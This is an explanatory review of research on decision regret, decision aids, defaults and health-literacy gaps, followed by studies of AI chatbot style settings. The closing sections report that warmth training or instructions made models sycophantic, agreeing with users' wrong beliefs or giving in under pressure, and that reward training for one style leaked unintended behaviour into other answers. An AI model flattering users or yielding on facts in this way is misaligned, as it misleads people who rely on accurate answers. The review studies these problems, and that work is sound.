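If new users choose a style themselves, they may also regret their choice. *Decision Regret Scale*, a page from OHRI, the Ottawa research institute that distributes the standard questionnaire, defines *decision regret* as "distress or remorse" after a healthcare decision. It involves self-blame, unlike disappointment. According to *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making*, a review about cancer and fertility, people may feel regret because they think they decided badly or because they learn that another option would have turned out better. A patient who decided carefully but was unlucky has reason to feel only the second kind.

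### The Decision Regret Scale

The scale has five statements about a past decision, and people answer each on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". For the three favourable statements, the answers score 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 points, starting with 0 for "strongly agree". For the two unfavourable statements, the order is reversed. The final score is the average across the five statements, and a higher score means more regret.

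Suppose Carol fills it in a year after her mastectomy, having since learned that the operation did not improve her chances of survival.

| Statement (slightly shortened) | Carol's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | Neither agree nor disagree | 50 |
| I regret the choice | Agree | 75 |
| I would make the same choice again | Disagree | 75 |
| The choice did me a lot of harm | Disagree | 25 |
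| The decision was a wise one | Neither agree nor disagree | 50 |
| **Score** | 275 ÷ 5 | **55** |

Suppose Ruth is content with her mastectomy but avoids the strongest answers, so she chooses "agree" for the favourable statements and "disagree" for the unfavourable ones. She scores 25 on each statement and 25 overall. *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* (Becerra-Perez, Menear and colleagues, 2016) classes scores from 5 to 25 as mild regret and scores of 30 or more as moderate to strong regret. Ruth would count as mildly regretful even though she has no regrets. The scale has no official cut-off, but researchers often treat scores above 25 as important regret.

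### Why decision aids may not reduce regret

Decision aids made almost no difference to regret in the Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*. In 22 trials with 3,707 participants, people who used an aid scored an average of 1.23 points lower on regret than people who got usual care, with a confidence interval from 3.05 lower to 0.59 higher. The reviewers rated this evidence as high certainty. Moving one answer by one step changes a person's score by 5 points, so the difference is equivalent to about one person in four lowering one answer by one step.

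This is puzzling because the same aids taught people a good deal and made them feel better informed. Perhaps there was little regret to reduce. Becerra-Perez and colleagues analysed data from 258 Canadian patients whom researchers phoned two weeks after a visit to a family doctor. The average regret score was 11.7, and 43% of patients scored 0. Across 44 studies of real health decisions, the average was 16.5.

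An aid can't improve a regret score of 0, but low regret only partly explains why aids have had little effect on average scores. If 57 patients in 100 have some regret, as in Canada, an average drop of 3 points across all patients would mean a drop of about 5 points among those 57. The Cochrane interval makes a larger benefit unlikely, even for people with some regret. Regret is also not low everywhere. In *Decision regret in patients with head-and-neck cancer undergoing radiotherapy*, 39% of patients scored above 25 for the decision to have radiotherapy. About half of the Canadians surveyed in *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* also scored above 25.

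Researchers may also measure regret too early to detect a benefit that appears later. A woman who has just had surgery may not know yet whether she will mind the result. PhenX Toolkit's *Regret about Healthcare Decisions*, a guide to using the scale, recommends measuring regret once people can reflect on a decision's effects. However, the available evidence suggests that an aid's effect may fade before then. In What Matters Most, the picture grid's advantage in regret appeared about a week after surgery and was no longer significant at 12 weeks. *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries* (Cheng, Bansback and colleagues, 2023) found that decision support tools reduced decisional conflict by 0.29 standard deviations soon after use. One to six months later, the reduction was 0.11 and no longer significant.

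Regret may also depend more on how things turn out than on how people decide, since poor physical health afterwards is one of the factors most often linked to it. But in the Canadian data, the strongest predictor was decisional conflict, which relates to how people decide. Of the patients with high conflict (a score of 25 or more), 22% had moderate to strong regret two weeks later, compared with 9% of the others. Becerra-Perez and colleagues take this as a reason to use decision aids.

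That conclusion seems too hopeful. Anxious people may score high on both questionnaires, in which case reducing their conflict might not reduce their regret. Even if conflict does cause regret, the gain would be small. About 20 in 100 of the Canadian patients had high conflict. If an aid halved that number, and the chance of moderate to strong regret fell from 22% to 9% for the 10 patients it helped, it would spare about one patient in 100 that regret, too few for a trial of ordinary size to detect. Independent raters also scored recordings of the consultations for how far the doctor shared the decision. Their scores had no relation to regret, although few of the doctors shared decisions much.

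The last explanation is that an aid might both reassure Carol that she had decided properly and make her more aware of what she gave up. These opposite effects could cancel out in the average, and the total score would not show this because it combines a statement about whether the choice was wise with one about whether it did harm. This explanation is plausible but has little direct support. The low starting point and the weak link between feeling informed and later regret are probably enough to explain the result.

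Although the average effect is near zero, a Hong Kong decision aid for breast cancer patients did reduce regret, according to *Design and Focus Test of a Preconsultation Decision Aid for Breast Cancer*, which describes an aid modelled on it. *Unexpected Outcomes of Measuring Decision Regret* (Oman, Durand and colleagues, 2022) reports that regret was hard to assess in research on breast cancer surgery, and that the questions themselves affected the patient.

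### When choosing itself hurts

In the trials of decision aids, people in both groups usually had a choice to make, so comparing the groups doesn't usually show whether people feel worse for having made the choice themselves. Regret is one of the outcomes that relatives most often report after deciding for someone who cannot (Elidor, Adekpedjou and colleagues, 2020, *Extent and Predictors of Decision Regret among Informal Caregivers Making Decisions*).

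Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009), in *Tragic Choices*, studied an extreme case, using interviews with 19 parents or couples whose newborns had died after doctors withdrew or limited life support. The parents had made the decision in the nine American cases, and the doctors had made it in the ten French cases. American parents often spoke of guilt. One, Bridget, kept thinking that her son would still be alive if he had stayed on the ventilator. None of the French parents mentioned guilt. A French mother, Nora, said she had no decision to regret because she hadn't made one.

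The two countries also differed in other ways. French hospitals, for instance, gave parents more consistent support from the same staff, which may have eased their grief. To isolate the effect of choosing, Botti and colleagues ran three experiments in which Cornell University students imagined being the parents of a premature baby with a brain haemorrhage. Some chose whether to continue the baby's treatment, and others read that the doctors had decided. The students then rated feelings such as distress, guilt and unhappiness from 1 to 9.

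| What the doctors did | Negative feelings: students who chose | Negative feelings: students whose doctors chose |
|---|---|---|
| Explained both options | 7.35 | 6.61 |
| Explained both options to choosers, but only withdrawal to the others | 7.35 | 7.53 |
| Explained both options, then continued treatment if the decision was theirs | 6.97 | 6.25 |
| Explained both options (repeat of the first comparison) | 7.42 | 6.40 |
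| Also said that nothing but withdrawal was worth doing | 6.81 | 6.89 |

Choosing made students feel worse by about 0.7 to 1 point when they knew both options and the doctors did not press for one. In the first two experiments the choosers were also more confident that the decision was the best one, so their distress did not come from doubt about it. Botti and colleagues attribute it to the feeling of having caused the death. The last row supports this explanation, because the gap disappeared when the doctors called withdrawal the only sensible course, presumably because the choice no longer felt like the parents' own. The doctors' opinion did not significantly change how many choosers opted for withdrawal.

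In the second row, students whose doctors never mentioned the option of continuing treatment felt worse than those whose doctors mentioned it and then made the decision. This is evidence against the idea that knowing the alternatives causes regret. People apparently want to know the options even when someone else chooses.

Choosers don't simply want to hand over the decision either. In the first experiment, students who chose rated their position just 1.6 out of 9, but rated the idea of letting the doctors decide only 2.7. Students whose doctors had decided liked their position much more (6.5 when they knew both options), yet were more eager to switch (4.8). The interviewed parents had similarly mixed feelings.

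The participants were students imagining a tragedy, and they rated their distress, not their regret. Still, the experiments show a weakness in the Decision Regret Scale. Three of its five statements are about whether the decision was right or wise, or whether the person would repeat it, so someone who feels terrible about a decision she is sure was right can get a low regret score. One American mother, Sharon, described something close to this: "What we had to do was right for Charlie but I felt against it."

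Choosing how warm a chatbot should be is far less serious than this, and few users will worry much about it. But the link between causing a result and feeling bad about it may carry over. A user who switches from Default to Candid and then gets a harsh answer on a bad day has more reason to blame herself than a user who never opened the menu. By the same reasoning, people should regret a bad result more after rejecting a default than after keeping it.

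That prediction is reasonable but largely untested for choices like these. The closest evidence comes from the advance-directive trials, where patients were equally satisfied whichever option the form preselected. But the average satisfaction of everyone who received a form is a poor guide to how the minority who changed the preselected option felt later. If the prediction is right, users have another reason to leave settings alone, and a company could mistake their caution for satisfaction with the defaults.

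### Regret about sharing information with a chatbot

The nearest evidence on AI comes from a Google DeepMind trial reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). The 992 participants first completed a long survey about their life, personality and values. They were then randomly assigned one of three chatbots and talked to it about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One chatbot used a summary of the survey answers, another used summaries of the earlier conversations, and the third had no information about the user.

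After the last session, participants rated three statements modelled on the Decision Regret Scale, such as whether sharing information about themselves had been the right decision. Compared with the chatbot that had no information about them, regret was 0.13 standard deviations higher with the survey-based chatbot and 0.08 higher with the one that remembered conversations. Neither difference was significant, but the researchers had planned the trial to detect differences of 0.30, so it could easily have missed one of 0.13. The larger difference was 0.14 points on a seven-point scale, or about 2 points out of 100, with a margin of error from slightly less regret to about 5 points more. A caption in the paper says that survey-based personalisation "may increase" regret, which is possible, but the trial doesn't establish it.

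Participants did not choose the personalisation or know which chatbot they had. The trial therefore tests whether people regret what they disclosed, not whether they regret a setting they chose. Someone could be glad she told a chatbot about her marriage and still wish she had set it to be blunter.

The other results suggest that people might not regret what they share because they don't notice how much they are sharing. Participants noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot or find it creepier. Over the days, participants in every group felt closer to the chatbot and rated it as more useful. They also revealed more about themselves each day. The number of disclosures grew fastest among users whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but these users didn't describe their conversations as more intimate than others did.

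Five days is also a short time for a disclosure to cause trouble, and these conversations took place in a protected study. Akbulut and colleagues offered to delete participants' data afterwards and report that one person asked for this. For real products, they recommend letting users find and remove what they have shared.

### Choices that people can undo

Being able to reverse a choice limits the harm from a bad one, but it can also make people less content with what they chose. In *Decisions and Revisions* (2002), the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert had photography students choose which of two of their own prints to keep. Students who could swap prints over the next few days ended up liking their print less than those who could not, and students who tried to predict their feelings did not foresee this.

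The usual explanation is that people persuade themselves to like a choice they can't change. Botti and colleagues describe this process and suggest that it fails when the decision is too painful. It may never start with an AI setting, because the user can always try something else. The prints experiment measured liking, not regret, so it doesn't show that reversible choices leave people worse off overall.

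Among the Canadian patients, who faced real decisions, those with the most regret most often mentioned referral to a surgeon, spinal decompression treatment, starting or continuing a drug, and waiting for a referral to a specialist. People can stop taking a drug and can often stop waiting. This is weak evidence, because only 29 patients had moderate to strong regret and the decisions differed in many ways besides reversibility. But it fits the idea that being able to change course doesn't protect people from regret unless they know when to do it.

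Users who choose a setting that trades candour for agreement may not regret that choice, even when it contributes to a decision they do regret. Suppose a user picks an agreeable style, asks about leaving her job to open a café, and gets only encouragement. She can change the style in seconds, but she has no reason to, because she never sees the objections. By the time the café fails, she can't undo the resignation. She may regret the café without connecting it to the setting, in which case a survey about the setting would record no regret.

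The Decision Regret Scale would need some changes to measure regret about an AI behaviour setting. According to the PhenX Toolkit, the scale suits a single, distinct decision and is a poor fit for an ongoing process such as a treatment plan. A setting that shapes hundreds of conversations is closer to a treatment plan. Researchers would probably learn more by asking users about a specific action they took on the assistant's advice, then checking which setting was on at the time.

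## Who uses decision aids and who benefits from them

Decision aids can help people on average while helping some much more than others. A disadvantaged patient may miss out because her clinic doesn't offer her an aid, because she doesn't open it, or because she learns less from it than other people do. Studies often measure only one of these problems, so their results can seem to conflict.

Much of this research is about *health literacy*. *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* (Richter, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the knowledge, motivation and competence to find, understand, judge and use health information when making decisions. About a quarter of the Dutch population has limited health literacy. Other researchers instead group people by education, income, race or neighbourhood, which overlap with health literacy but are not the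 same.

### The Alliance trial

*Impact of a Web-Based Decision Aid on Socioeconomically Disadvantaged Patients' Engagement* (Schumacher, Hanlon and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on who opens a decision aid in ordinary practice. This stepped-wedge trial, run by the US research group Alliance for Clinical Trials in Oncology, recruited 576 women with breast cancer at ten clinics that serve many disadvantaged patients. The clinics switched at different times from usual care to a website that compared mastectomy with breast-conserving surgery, using videos and text at the reading level of a 13- or 14-year-old. Clinics were supposed to email every new patient a link before she saw the surgeon, and women who had trouble getting online could use a tablet at the clinic.

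Of the 573 women in the analysis, 309 joined after their clinic had switched.

| Stage | Women remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Joined after the clinic switched | 309 | |
| Said the clinic had offered the aid | 198 | 111 |
| Agreed to receive it | 186 | 12 |
| Looked at it before seeing the surgeon | 136 | 50 |

Only 44% of the 309 women saw the decision aid, mainly because many did not recall being offered it. Few refused it, and 136 of the 198 who recalled an offer (69%) saw it.

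Clinics seem to have offered the aid fairly evenly, since the women who recalled an offer did not differ from the rest in race, education or neighbourhood deprivation. But among women who had agreed to receive the link, 77% of white women looked at the aid, compared with 50% of black women. By education, 89% of women with a graduate degree looked at it, compared with 59% of those who had not gone beyond high school. Women from deprived areas were also less likely to look, although the percentages given for them (22% and 50%) don't fit the overall figure of 73%.

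### Effects on engagement and knowledge

The researchers compared all the women in each group, whether or not they had seen the aid. They measured engagement in two ways and found no significant difference in either. The aid group scored 0.8 points lower (−2.1 to 0.6) on a scale from 5 to 25 for confidence in dealing with doctors. Most women scored close to the maximum, which left little room for improvement. The researchers also counted how often each woman asked a question, voiced a worry or stated a view during the recorded consultation. The average count was 23, and the aid group's average was higher by 2.5 (−4.1 to 9.2).

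In these counts, women from deprived areas spoke up about 6 fewer times than other women (1 to 11 fewer). The aid's estimated effect was almost the same in both groups, at 2.0 more times in deprived areas and 2.2 more elsewhere. But only 59 of the women in the aid group lived in deprived areas, and the difference between the two effects has a margin of error of about 7 either way, which is larger than the original gap of 6. The trial could have missed the aid closing that gap or doubling it.

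*Impact of a web‐based breast cancer surgery decision aid on knowledge* (Schumacher, Hanlon and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on five questions asked after the consultation. The aid group averaged 69.6% correct and the usual-care group 66.1%, an adjusted difference of 2.7 points (−5.6 to 11.0). Black women scored about 8 points lower than white women, and women without a college degree scored about 6 points lower than those with one. After adjustment for race and education, the difference for deprived areas was only 2 points, with an interval that includes zero, although the paper concludes that socioeconomically disadvantaged women also knew less.

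Women in the aid group nevertheless felt better informed, by 1.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (0.2 to 2.6). The women gave this rating before they saw the surgeon but took the knowledge test afterwards, when the surgeon's explanation could have helped both groups. The aid group therefore may not have had Carol's problem of feeling informed without being so. Schumacher and colleagues hope that feeling informed will give patients the confidence to speak up, but their results on engagement offer little support for this so far.

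### Why the trial found so little

The researchers mainly blame the pandemic. They had planned to visit each clinic to help staff fit the aid into their routine, but managed only four successful visits before March 2020. After that, clinics had more urgent problems. In the team's pilot study, 85% of patients had looked at the aid, and the aid group's average knowledge score was 80%, compared with 66% for the usual-care group.

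On those figures, low use could explain the result on knowledge. If a gain of 14 points came entirely from the 85% who looked at the aid, they gained about 16 points each on average. If only 44% looked and they gained the same amount, the average gain across the whole group would be about 7 points, which is well within the trial's margin of error. The trial therefore doesn't show that the aid failed to teach the women who read it.

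The pandemic also made the two groups hard to compare. In the aid group, 91% of women enrolled after the pandemic began, compared with 37% in usual care, and women who enrolled later spoke up more in consultations whether or not they had the aid. The researchers adjusted for this, but with so few usual-care patients from the later period, the results depend heavily on the adjustment. The trial also enrolled fewer patients than the 1,050 planned. Schumacher and colleagues say it still had adequate power, but for the count of active behaviours that meant an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 11.6, which is half the average count.

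They also suggest that a website sent before the appointment may not suit disadvantaged patients. The opening rates are consistent with this, as are some patients' interviews. *A mixed methods systematic review of cancer treatment decision-making in vulnerable populations* (Blanchard, McInerney and colleagues, 2026) found that many patients wanted a clinician to explain things in person, and that older and less educated patients were less comfortable with online information. One British patient who had the internet at home said looking online would be "the last thing I'd do". The review concludes that short, clear aids delivered face to face suit these patients better than aids they use alone. This is plausible, but it rests on comparing patients' accounts with the features of different aids, not on a trial of the same aid delivered both ways.

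### Aids made for people with low literacy

Other research suggests that decision aids help disadvantaged people most. The main source is *Do Interventions Designed to Support Shared Decision-Making Reduce Health Inequalities?* (Durand, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014), a review of 19 studies with 4,505 participants. The studies tested decision aids and other decision support, such as coaching, among people with low incomes, little education or low literacy, people from ethnic minorities, and people in areas with poor medical services.

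The reviewers pooled ten of the studies and found that knowledge rose by 0.94 standard deviations. Without one non-randomised study of 73 African American men, the gain was 0.56. Across all the outcomes measured on a scale, the average effect was 0.82 in studies that compared groups without proper randomisation and 0.32 (0.01 to 0.63) in randomised trials, which are the more reliable guide.

These averages show that disadvantaged people benefit, but not whether they benefit more than others. Only seven studies compared the two groups, and the gap narrowed in five of them. The reviewers did not pool these comparisons, and only two of the seven were randomised trials. A gap can also narrow because people who already know most of the answers have little left to learn, so we should be cautious about saying that aids help disadvantaged people most.

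Individual studies give a better idea of how design might matter. In one of the trials, 450 people deciding about prostate screening used either an aid that presented the facts as entertainment or an audio-booklet with the same facts. People with low literacy felt less conflicted after the entertaining version, while the format made no difference to people with high literacy. Another study asked 146 people what care they would want if they developed advanced dementia. Those with low literacy were more likely to want aggressive treatment after hearing a description of the disease, but this difference disappeared once everyone had watched a two-minute video of a patient, apparently because the description alone had not given everyone the same picture of the disease.

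*A decision aid to support informed choices about bowel cancer screening*, by Smith, Trevena and colleagues, describes an Australian trial of an aid made for adults with little education. The researchers recruited people in parts of New South Wales where education levels were low and unemployment was high. Some received the aid, a booklet and DVD in simple language, and others received the government's standard screening booklet. According to ecancer's *Informed choice less effective in getting people to do bowel cancer test* (2011), people with the aid were better able to make an informed choice, but they were less positive about the test and fewer completed it.

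Whether that is a success depends on the aim. An informed person may reasonably decline a test, but *A decision aid to support informed choice about bowel cancer screening*, a commentary on the trial, notes that regular testing cuts deaths from bowel cancer by up to 27% among those who do it. If disadvantaged people received the aid and everyone else received ordinary encouragement to be tested, inequality in deaths from bowel cancer could grow even as choices became more equal in quality. Because the trial included only people with less education, it can't show whether they gained more from the aid than others would have.

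Two reviews from 2026 are mildly encouraging. *Impact of Decision Aids for Shared Decision-Making* (Sdinami, Conti and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 studies of early breast cancer, some of which found benefits for women with lower literacy or status, especially from aids with pictures or simple language. In Blanchard and colleagues' review, five of the seven studies that measured knowledge found an improvement, as did six of the seven that measured decisional conflict. But the reviews overlap, as both draw on research into the picture grid from What Matters Most. That grid narrowed a gap in knowledge but not in the match between treatment and preferences.

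### Why both sets of results can be right

The studies differ in whom they count. Researchers testing an aid usually give it to people who have agreed to take part, and often make sure they read it. Schumacher and colleagues point out that one trial of a breast surgery website enrolled patients only after they had logged in. In that trial, 61% of the aid group got more than 80% of the knowledge questions right, compared with 43% of the comparison group. In the Alliance trial, which included everyone at the clinic who consented, the figures were 18% and 15%.

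An aid can therefore help less educated readers more and still widen the gap between groups. Suppose that the Alliance website raised knowledge by 15 points among readers who had not gone beyond high school and by 12 points among readers with graduate degrees. Using the trial's opening rates, the average gains among everyone who agreed to receive it would be:

- high school or less: 0.59 × 15 ≈ 9 points
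- graduate degree: 0.89 × 12 ≈ 11 points

The graduates' lead over less educated readers would grow even though each graduate learned less from the aid. For the lead to stay the same, less educated readers would have to gain about one and a half times as much as graduates (0.89 ÷ 0.59).

Ten of the 21 interventions in Durand and colleagues' review were designed for disadvantaged people, which the reviewers acknowledge is unusual. Such aids are rare in the trials behind the main evidence. *Prioritizing Equity in Design and Implementation of Consumer-Facing Digital Resources* (Smith, Ayre and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 11% of the decision aids in a Cochrane review were made for, or tested with, socially disadvantaged people.

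### How readable existing aids are

Most decision aids available to patients are difficult for people with limited health literacy. Richter and colleagues examined 198 Dutch decision aids that were available in 2021 and met basic international standards. Two researchers checked each aid against criteria for its layout, its content and how it presented risks.

| Feature | Aids with it, out of 198 |
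|---|---|
| Easy-to-read font | 198 |
| Chances of outcomes given in numbers | 160 |
| Medical terms defined | 104 |
| Rows of small figures or similar pictures to show risks | 92 |
| Short, simple sentences | 31 |
| Key points repeated at the end of each section or page | 17 |
| Same risk described both positively and negatively | 10 |
| Made together with people with limited health literacy | 4 |

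The decision aids were generally laid out well but often worded poorly. Many clear texts would fail the standard for short sentences, which required each sentence to have fewer than ten words. It is harder to excuse the 94 aids that left at least some medical terms unexplained. The researchers did the ratings themselves and did not test whether patients understood the texts.

The four aids developed with people who have limited health literacy were much simpler, with one option to a page and an illustration of each, but they gave no numbers. The one on knee arthritis says that infections "may occur very rarely", which one patient may read as 1 in 50 and another as 1 in 10,000. Nobody had yet tested whether people chose better with these aids than with the longer ones. For online aids, Smith, Ayre and colleagues suggest a short main text with details that readers can open. This would keep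 the numbers available, though people who are less comfortable with text might open them less often.

### Whether defaults narrow the gap

A default might help people who never open a decision aid or menu, because it applies to them anyway. *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?* (Mrkva, Posner and colleagues, 2021) tested whether defaults help some people more than others. In the first experiment, 825 members of an online panel made five hypothetical financial decisions, each with an answer that would save the most money. For each decision, the researchers randomly assigned whether the best answer, a worse answer or no answer was preselected.

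In one of five decisions, participants chose a credit card while imagining that they would always make only the minimum payment. The best card had the lowest interest rate but paid no cash back. When that card was preselected, 72% chose it, compared with 66% when no card was preselected and 52% when a different card was. Across all five decisions, the corresponding figures were 78%, 71% and 62%.

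Defaults had more than twice as large an effect on people in the lower half for socioeconomic status, a combination of education, income and occupation, as on those in the upper half, so a good default narrowed the gap between the two groups and a bad one widened it. Differences in numerical skill and financial knowledge largely accounted for the larger effect, probably because people who know less about a subject are less sure what they want. Participants didn't expect defaults to sway them, predicting they would do about equally well with a good default (65% correct) and a bad one (64%).

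Later experiments mostly agreed. In April 2020, 305 people answered questions about avoiding COVID-19, and good defaults raised correct answers from 64% to 72%. The effect was over four times larger among people of below-average status. In an experiment that included business students, status made no difference, but financial knowledge still did. Mrkva and colleagues also had survey data on 753 Americans whose employers had automatically enrolled them in pensions. Slightly under half had kept the default contribution or investments, and people with lower status were more likely to do so. These data don't show that they benefited, because the default contribution was probably too low for many of them.

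The same limit applies to decisions that depend on personal preference. Most of the questions had a right answer, so the researchers knew which default was good. They also asked three questions with no right answer, about flight insurance, laptops and painkillers. People with lower status, less financial knowledge or weaker numerical skills were again more likely to keep the preselected option, even though it had no particular merit.

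A default therefore helps the less informed only if it suits them. Suppose people choose between two options, and 40 in 100 less informed people and 10 in 100 better informed people keep whatever is preselected. The people who keep the default would guess if nothing were preselected. Everyone else picks the option that suits them.

| Default | Less informed people with the wrong option, per 100 | Better informed people with the wrong option, per 100 | Gap |
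|---|---|---|---|
| Suits 90% of people | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Suits 50% | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Suits 10% | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| None | 20 | 5 | 15 |

These numbers are invented, but the same pattern appears whenever less informed people are more likely to keep the default. A default that suits nearly everyone almost eliminates the gap. If opinion is evenly divided, as it was on the blank advance directives in 2020, a default is no better than a random choice. If a company sets the default to suit itself, its least informed customers suffer most of the harm.

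Shortening the list of options also depends on the designer knowing which options are best. In another of Mrkva and colleagues' experiments, 43% of people chose correctly from ten options and 68% from two, a larger improvement than from a good default (40% to 55%). But the researchers could keep two of the best options only because they knew the right answer. For a setting such as candour, a designer would first have to find out what each user wants, and a short question would miss anyone who skipped it.

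## Tests of whether AI settings do what their labels say

To choose well, users need to know what each setting does as well as what they want from an assistant. Decision aids for patients take their figures from clinical trials. The nearest equivalent for ChatGPT's warmth setting is a line on OpenAI's help page, which says that users can "keep the same capabilities, but adjust the vibe" but cites no test of this. Researchers have tested similar claims on other models, with mixed results.

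### How a setting reaches the model

The easiest way to implement a setting is to add a few sentences of instructions to the *system prompt*, the text the company gives the model before the user's first message. For example, ChatGPT's former Nerdy style used an instruction to be a "playful and wise AI mentor". Instructions are easy to add and remove because they don't change the model itself. But the model may follow them loosely, or stop following them as the conversation goes on.

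A company can also train the model further (*fine-tuning*), either by showing it examples of the desired style or by scoring its answers and reinforcing the ones that score well. Fine-tuning usually has a stronger effect than an instruction, but it can also change answers the company didn't mean to change. OpenAI used both an instruction and rewards for its Nerdy setting, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins in those responses. The rewards applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present. Even so, as mentions of goblins became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instruction.

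Training can also change behaviour in too few situations. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model trained to be candid about essays might still overpraise a business plan.

The third method changes the model's internal activity as it writes. At each word, the model produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers average the activations for texts that express one quality, do the same for texts that express its opposite, and use the difference to push the model in the direction they want:

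new activations = old activations + strength × (average for one quality − average for its opposite)

The strength must be high enough to have a noticeable effect but not so high that the writing becomes incoherent. OpenAI doesn't explain on its help page which method the warmth setting uses.

### Training models to be warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training models to be warm makes them less accurate. They used five models: GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and two sizes of Llama. They posted the first version of the paper in 2025 as *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

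The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style. They told it to keep every fact but add empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings. They then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten replies and asked the original and warm versions the same questions.

| Test | What it measures | Increase in wrong answers (percentage points) |
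|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Resistance to promoting conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

The original models got 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training added about 7 wrong answers per 100 questions, after adjusting for differences between tests and models. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points, but all four averages in the table are below that range, so 7 is the safer figure.

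The gap widened when the question included something personal. The warm models gave about 12 more wrong answers per 100 than the originals when the user mentioned feeling sad, and 11 more when the user suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France. This matters for a menu because people who want comfort may be the most likely to choose a warm assistant.

Ibrahim and colleagues also checked whether something other than warmth was responsible. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length barely changed the result. The researchers trained three of the original models in the same way on replies rewritten in a cold style, and the error rates of these cold models ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher.

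The researchers also gave those three models the warmth instructions as a system prompt, without any training. This lowered accuracy too, though by less than training did and less consistently across models and tests. When the user stated a wrong belief, accuracy still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for the larger Llama.

### What this means for ChatGPT's warmth setting

OpenAI's statement about capabilities could be true and still mislead people. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals, and the smallest did clearly worse on one test. But the same models made more mistakes in conversation. A model can correctly name the capital of France on a test and still agree with a sad user who thinks it is London. OpenAI separately promises that answers will stay as long and complete as before, but this promise covers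 only the Less warmth setting, not More.

The results apply most directly to products whose makers fine-tune a model to be warm with everyone, as makers of companion apps may do. The test of instructions is closer to a menu setting, but it covered only three models, all from 2024. Its instructions also went further than OpenAI's description of the More setting, which is "sincere and kind, with a friendly tone". The results of the cold training are a rough guide to the Less setting and are fairly reassuring. The study did not test ChatGPT's own settings, and its results provide no evidence about emoji, headers or styles such as Candid.

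### Whether warmth is to blame

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that most of the damage comes from the training itself. They added a comparison that Ibrahim and colleagues had left out, training models on the same kind of conversations but keeping the replies in their original tone. The table averages their results on three of the tests Ibrahim's team used (TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA).

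| Model | Change in accuracy, original replies | Change in accuracy, warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4 points | −6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | −6 points | −6 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | −9 points | −5 points |

Warm replies did no more harm on average than ordinary ones. Shi and colleagues' explanation is that training a model on long conversations makes it worse at short factual questions because the two are so different.

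This is a serious challenge, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. If training on conversations always reduced accuracy, the cold models should have become less accurate too, and they mostly did not. Shi and colleagues trained only small models, on about ten times as many conversations, and small models seem to lose abilities more easily. Almost any further training may harm small models, while larger ones may be harmed mainly by training for warmth.

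A second experiment by the same team is less favourable to warmth than the paper's title suggests. This time the training questions resembled the test questions, and GPT-4o answered them either always warmly or in a tone that suited the subject, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. Warm training now barely reduced factual accuracy. But on a test of whether models under pressure contradict what they otherwise treat as true, it lowered scores by 9 to 23 points in all three models. The warm models also scored 7 to 29 points below the models with varied tone, so being warm about everything seems to do harm even when factual accuracy holds up.

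The effects of instructions depended on the model and the task. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 73% to 62%. The same instruction lowered Llama's medical reasoning score from 43% to 22% but raised its mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the detailed prompt also helped it reason. GPT-4o-mini scored highest on general knowledge when told to be warm about feelings and direct about facts.

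*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports similar variation among 13 small models that were told to play more or less agreeable characters. In many of the models, especially Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic, but in others agreeableness made no difference or had the opposite effect. A company that tests a setting on one model therefore can't assume the label will be accurate on another.

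Many tests also confuse warmth with agreement. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) give the example of a manager who is angry about a missed deadline and believes a colleague missed it on purpose. A good reply acknowledges the anger and still points out that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. The researchers scored these two skills separately in eight widely used models, each talking to a simulated user who kept pressing for a particular answer.

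Under this pressure the models tended to give in. When instructed to put accuracy first, they tended to become cold and dismissive instead, so a label for a candid style would need a warning too. These results don't show how often ordinary users would have either problem, because the researchers favoured scenarios that another model had already failed.

### Whether a setting lasts through a conversation

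A label should also tell users whether the assistant will still behave as they chose after several messages. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model vs. User*, using ten-turn conversations. They set an assistant to favour one of two values while a user pushed towards the same value or the opposite one. The pairs were self-direction against security, and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) against power. The assistants were two Llama models and one Qwen model, and another language model, Gemma, simulated all the users.

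The researchers compared four ways of setting the value.

| Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| A fixed instruction | The text stayed fluent, but the value often faded |
| An instruction, with reminders when the assistant drifted | Similar fading; for self-direction against security, reminders were no better than a fixed instruction |
| A fixed shift in activations | The value lasted better, but in some directions the text broke down into repetition |
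| A shift that is weaker when the model already leans the right way | The same breakdown, usually milder |

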